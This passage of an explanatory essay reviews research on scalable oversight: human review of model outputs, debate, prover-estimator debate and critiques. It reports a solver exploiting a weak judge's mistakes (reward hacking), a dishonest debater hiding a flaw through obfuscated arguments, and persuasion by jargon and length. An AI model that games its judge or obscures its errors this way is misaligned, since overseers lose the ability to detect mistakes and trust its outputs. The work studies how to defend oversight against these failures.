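| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
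|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed the committee's overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to the total, and fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which took away 5.6. That loss cut the share of questions on which the committee could correct Sonnet from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect choice between the committee's answer and Sonnet's would now score about 72% instead of 78%.

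Committees approved more unsafe robot plans when they had help. They wrongly approved 10.3% of the unsafe plans when unaided, 18.8% with suggested answers and 15.1% with subtasks. They did get better at recognising safe plans with help.

Seeing the right answer among the suggestions often didn't help. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion chose the right one, which is worse than picking at random from three answers. Raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so either its argument for that answer was more persuasive or the question misled people and Sonnet in the same way.

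The subtasks were supposed to direct raters' effort to the parts where Gemini was unsure. On the questions about cultures, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

These results come from crowd workers, and specialists might be more willing to overrule a model. But wrong recommendations also swayed the physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial.

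The study also can't establish that the help caused the changes. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, apparently without assigning people at random, and some groups were small. For example, only 11 people judged the robot plans without help. But less able raters would probably have done worse on all the questions. Instead, in both conditions, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if people were copying the model.

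Some of the harm may have come from weak assistants. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the judges' accuracy by 26.3 points, but Sonnet wrote them without web search. It had web search when the researchers measured its own accuracy on those questions. On a small set of questions about bias and fairness, though, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

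The 78.0% figure is also hard to reach in practice, because someone must know when to believe the committee. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, people, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules did 0.3 points worse on average than the more accurate of the two sources alone. They had also chosen tasks on which models often fail. If a model is right 98% of the time, people can correct at most 2% of its answers, and those answers are likely to be harder to find.

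### People improve, but the model may not

Other experiments suggest that this problem is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining the two helped when the people were better than the AI but hurt when the AI was better.

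Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

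These findings are compatible. If a person scores 60, a model scores 80 and the two together score 72, the model has helped the person but the person has made the model's answers worse. Studies often report only the first effect, but the second shows whether human review improves a model's output.

The comparison with the better of the two is a little unfair, because people may not know in advance which is better. The experiments also covered many tasks besides checking, including creative work. Still, the 2024 result is bad news for reviewing expert-level models, because the losses occurred where the AI was stronger.

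Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This may be because the experiments that divided the work differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend controlled tests. AI agents found the 2026 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage and otherwise relied on a second agent, which could have made the same mistakes.

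### The case for debate

Debate has the most developed theory of the four methods. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They proved that a judge with limited computing power could, in principle, decide very hard questions by watching two powerful debaters.

The proof relies on the debaters narrowing their disagreement. Suppose a model defends a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

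*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less mathematical example. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. After several exchanges, the dispute depends only on which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

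Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In experiments in 2023 and 2024 where debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned by the researchers. Kenton and colleagues then tested debate without a hidden text in 2024, and it no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, so some of the earlier gain probably came from the quotations.

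*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for debate with human judges, and its experiment does not depend on a hidden text. Non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject. About half started with a false belief about it, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

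Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin flip. Guessing would have raised their expected accuracy to 50%, and the percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates, so a group that guessed could have scored as high by luck. Confident verdicts were more accurate. In a larger sample that included people from another condition, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only about a quarter of all verdicts.

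Whether truth has an advantage also depends on how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tactics such as using jargon or making an argument longer moved human verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate when weaker models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance.

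All these experiments used debate to help a judge reach a verdict, but debate was originally meant for training models, and the evidence for that use is more encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, because the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the judge also saw a critique from an opposing model, its verdicts stayed informative for much longer and the solver stayed close to its best accuracy.

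The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. The two-point gain matters less than the stability, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but that may be too short to explain a subtle error. Because the judge was a model and the problems had definite final answers, it is unclear how well the method would work with human judges and open-ended tasks.

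### Flaws that neither side can find

Narrowing a disagreement works only if the honest debater can tell where the mistake is. In 2020 Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, flawed arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. They had appeared in experiments on debate.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which is impractical at this size, so the opponent has to guess. The debater then divides the chosen range into ten more, and after a few rounds the opponent will almost certainly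 be disputing a claim that is true.

In this example, the judge could run the quick test, but most expert work has no such test. An economist might be sure that a forecast based on 200 assumptions is wrong but be unable to say which assumption is at fault. The economist could then lose to a worse forecaster in a debate that required naming the faulty assumption.

*Prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, removes the need to find the flaw:

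1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two models repeat this for the chosen claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points by correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If one of the ten claims is false, these estimates are about right, and the prover can't improve on them because it can't identify the false claim either. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

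Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from gaining much on average, without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer all of the smaller claims itself, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates cannot have a large effect on the conclusion.

The researchers measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies favour a drug, because four out of six do. If exactly one of those four is flawed, and each is equally likely to be the flawed one, then each has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all six of its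 steps, an error in any step would make the proof fail, so ρ is 6.

This difference grows with every round, because the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is roughly ρ to the power of the number of rounds. After five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for an argument like the one about studies and about 7,800 for the proof. The proof also has about 7,800 individual steps if each step splits into six more every time. Debate therefore saves little work compared with checking everything when every step of an argument is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

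When an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. It allows more false rejections to avoid false passes, which is usually safer.

The result also assumes that the person answers the simple question at the end correctly. Each claim can be split into only a few parts at a time, because every additional part multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by about eight. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so any particular verdict could still be wrong. Nobody has yet published an experiment with the paper's method. The paper's original main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who joined later found and corrected. The revised version appeared in July 2026.

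### When help adds information

Showing people a model's evidence without its verdict makes it harder for them to copy the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of help in a fact-checking task. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

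The raters then got help from the fact-checker on the difficult sentences. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdicts and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that the raters were now right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

This is the clearest case of help that adds information, but the benefit may not last. As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate.

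People also never reviewed the sentences about which the fact-checker was confident. Those sentences contained about 125 of its 236 mistakes, so helping the raters could not fix more than half of the mistakes. An organisation using this method would also need people to check some of the confident verdicts, such as a random sample.

A critique necessarily expresses an opinion, so it is not always possible to give a judge evidence without a verdict. Elasky and colleagues studied when critiques are useful, using models as judges of programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of critic and judge, the critic reduced the judge's false-pass rate by 7 to 10 points and left its false-rejection rate roughly unchanged. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's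 opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic would help human judges only if it notices things they would miss and they check what it says.

A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that one critique may give judges much of the benefit of debate, at least when the critic's point is easy to check. If the critic only says that an argument "seems weak", the judge can do little except agree or disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a judge can verify, and reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

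Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own verdict before they see the model's. This seems worth trying, but it may not be enough. The raters in *EduPanel* gave their own verdicts first and still accepted 56% of the planted errors.

Whichever method an organisation uses, it can test whether people are copying the model by measuring their accuracy separately on the model's right and wrong outputs. Someone who copies a model that is right 98% of the time will score 98% overall without catching any of its mistakes.
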